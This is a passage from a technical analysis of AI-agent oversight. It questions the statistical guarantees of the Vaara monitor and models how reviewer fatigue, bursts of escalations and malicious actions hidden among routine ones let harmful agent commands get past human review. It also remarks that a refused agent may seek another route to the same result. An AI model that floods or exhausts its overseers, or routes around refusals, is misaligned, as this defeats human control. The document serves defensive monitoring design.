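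The description gives no formula for the interval's initial width, which could be a built-in default or come from other data. Vaara's *Adaptive AI Agent Execution Layer*, which covers version 0.5.3, describes optional calibration on synthetic traces from simulated benign, careless and adversarial agents. If the width came from such traces, the guarantee would apply to further simulated traces, not to the team's agent. Version 0.5.3 also had stricter limits of 0.3 and 0.7, under which the same interval would have sent the transfer to a human.

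Vaara's developer, Henri Sirkkavaara, claims a coverage guarantee that holds regardless of the input distribution. The first interval can't have this guarantee, because any interval chosen before seeing data, other than the full range, fails for some distribution. If the outcome is audited severity and every first transfer is harmless, every outcome is 0 (the severity reported for an allowed call in the description's code example), and the interval never contains it. In version 0.5.3, the guarantee is for the "true risk", which may instead mean the probability of harm. But if 60% of first transfers were fraudulent, the interval would never contain that probability either.

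The claim is more plausible for long-run coverage after many outcomes. Version 0.5.3 adjusts its miss rate with FACI, a form of adaptive conformal inference, which can keep long-run coverage near its target on any sequence. This requires an outcome for every call that counts towards the average. In the code example, the application reports outcomes only for allowed calls, so any such guarantee would exclude blocked calls. It also wouldn't guarantee coverage for any particular call.

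The description states that real outcomes narrow the interval, but a valid interval has to widen if the scorer's errors are often larger than 0.19. Vaara also changes the weights of its five risk signals as outcomes arrive, so last month's errors come from a scorer with different weights.

The project's benchmarks test an optional attack classifier, not the coverage of the intervals. In a held-out test, the classifier detected 85.6% of attacks and raised false alarms on 5.1% of benign calls. To test coverage, the team could run Vaara in shadow mode, which records decisions without enforcing them. The team could then audit a random sample of calls in a sandbox and count how often the severity exceeds the upper bound, with a separate count for calls that Vaara would have allowed.

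### The cost of a review

A person reviewing a held action may approve it by mistake, but every rule so far assumes that a held action does no harm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, studies this problem with 125 coding-agent actions, which he labelled as safe, requiring approval, or requiring blocking.

In his cost table, escalating an action costs 1 if the action is safe or if a human should block it. Allowing an action that needs approval costs 5, and allowing one that a human should block costs 50. If an action has probability p of being one that a human should block and is otherwise safe, allowing it costs 50p on average, so escalation is worthwhile when p is above 2%. This calculation needs a probability of harm, which a severity interval doesn't provide. The team could use the harm rates of its score groups, with their uncertainty.

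The calculation changes when reviewers tire. Turan assumes that a reviewer catches a dangerous action on the ℓ-th review with probability

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews a person can do before attention declines. If a reviewer catches only a fraction r of dangerous actions and each mistake costs 50, escalation is worthwhile only when p is above 2%/r. For an exhausted reviewer with r = 0.2, that is 10%.

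| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through | If the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this simulation, escalating everything was always worse than escalating about two thirds of the actions. Turan stresses that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that no real reviewers took part. Two thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, far more than in an ordinary log, so the best escalation rates don't apply to the coding team. The formula also generously assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes mistakes.

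Reviewers may not agree on which actions are risky. Turan had a language model label the same actions in three reviewer roles. The cautious reviewer called 45 safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Agreement among the three was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If human reviewers differ as much, a threshold calibrated on one person's labels controls harm only as that person judges it.

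### A burst that fills the review queue

Suppose the team runs many copies of its agent in parallel, and all of them read the same broken configuration file. Within ten minutes, the monitor escalates 60 commands, and every fifth one is harmful. The reviewer can handle 25 actions a day and has already handled 15. At three minutes per review, the last command waits about three hours for a decision.

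The harmful commands come up at reviews 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 75. Under Turan's formula, the reviewer always catches the first two, catches the one at review 50 half of the time, and catches each of the last three 20% of the time. On average, the reviewer catches 6.8 of the 12 and the other 5.2 execute.

The team could raise the threshold and review only the 30 highest scores. If these include 10 of the 12 harmful commands, evenly spread, the reviewer misses about 1.5 of them. Together with the two that the monitor allows, about 3.5 harmful commands execute. If the 30 highest scores include only eight harmful commands, about 5.2 execute, and the team gains only time. A higher threshold therefore helps only if the scores still rank actions well during a burst, when the scorer may be least accurate.

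Reviewing the cause once would be better. If the reviewer recognizes the broken file at the fifth command and pauses every run that has read it, none of the 12 harmful commands executes. To make this likely, the team can group held actions by shared files and error messages, and automatically pause new work when the queue passes a set length.

A moving threshold could make the burst worse. In the earlier example, five harmful commands raise λ by about 0.25. A monitor that was holding scores of at least 0.7 would then hold those of at least about 0.45, sending more commands to an exhausted reviewer. The theory requires that holding every command brings the loss to zero, which isn't true if the reviewer approves harmful ones.

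An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that escalated 26% of them stopped every attack until there were about 100 routine actions, when some began to succeed.

The team can again assume that holds are harmless if it treats an unanswered request as a refusal and limits how many reviews one person does in a shift. During a burst of requests, agents then sit idle until a reviewer is free. Refusals can also make an agent try another route to the same result, so pausing the whole run is safer than refusing individual commands.
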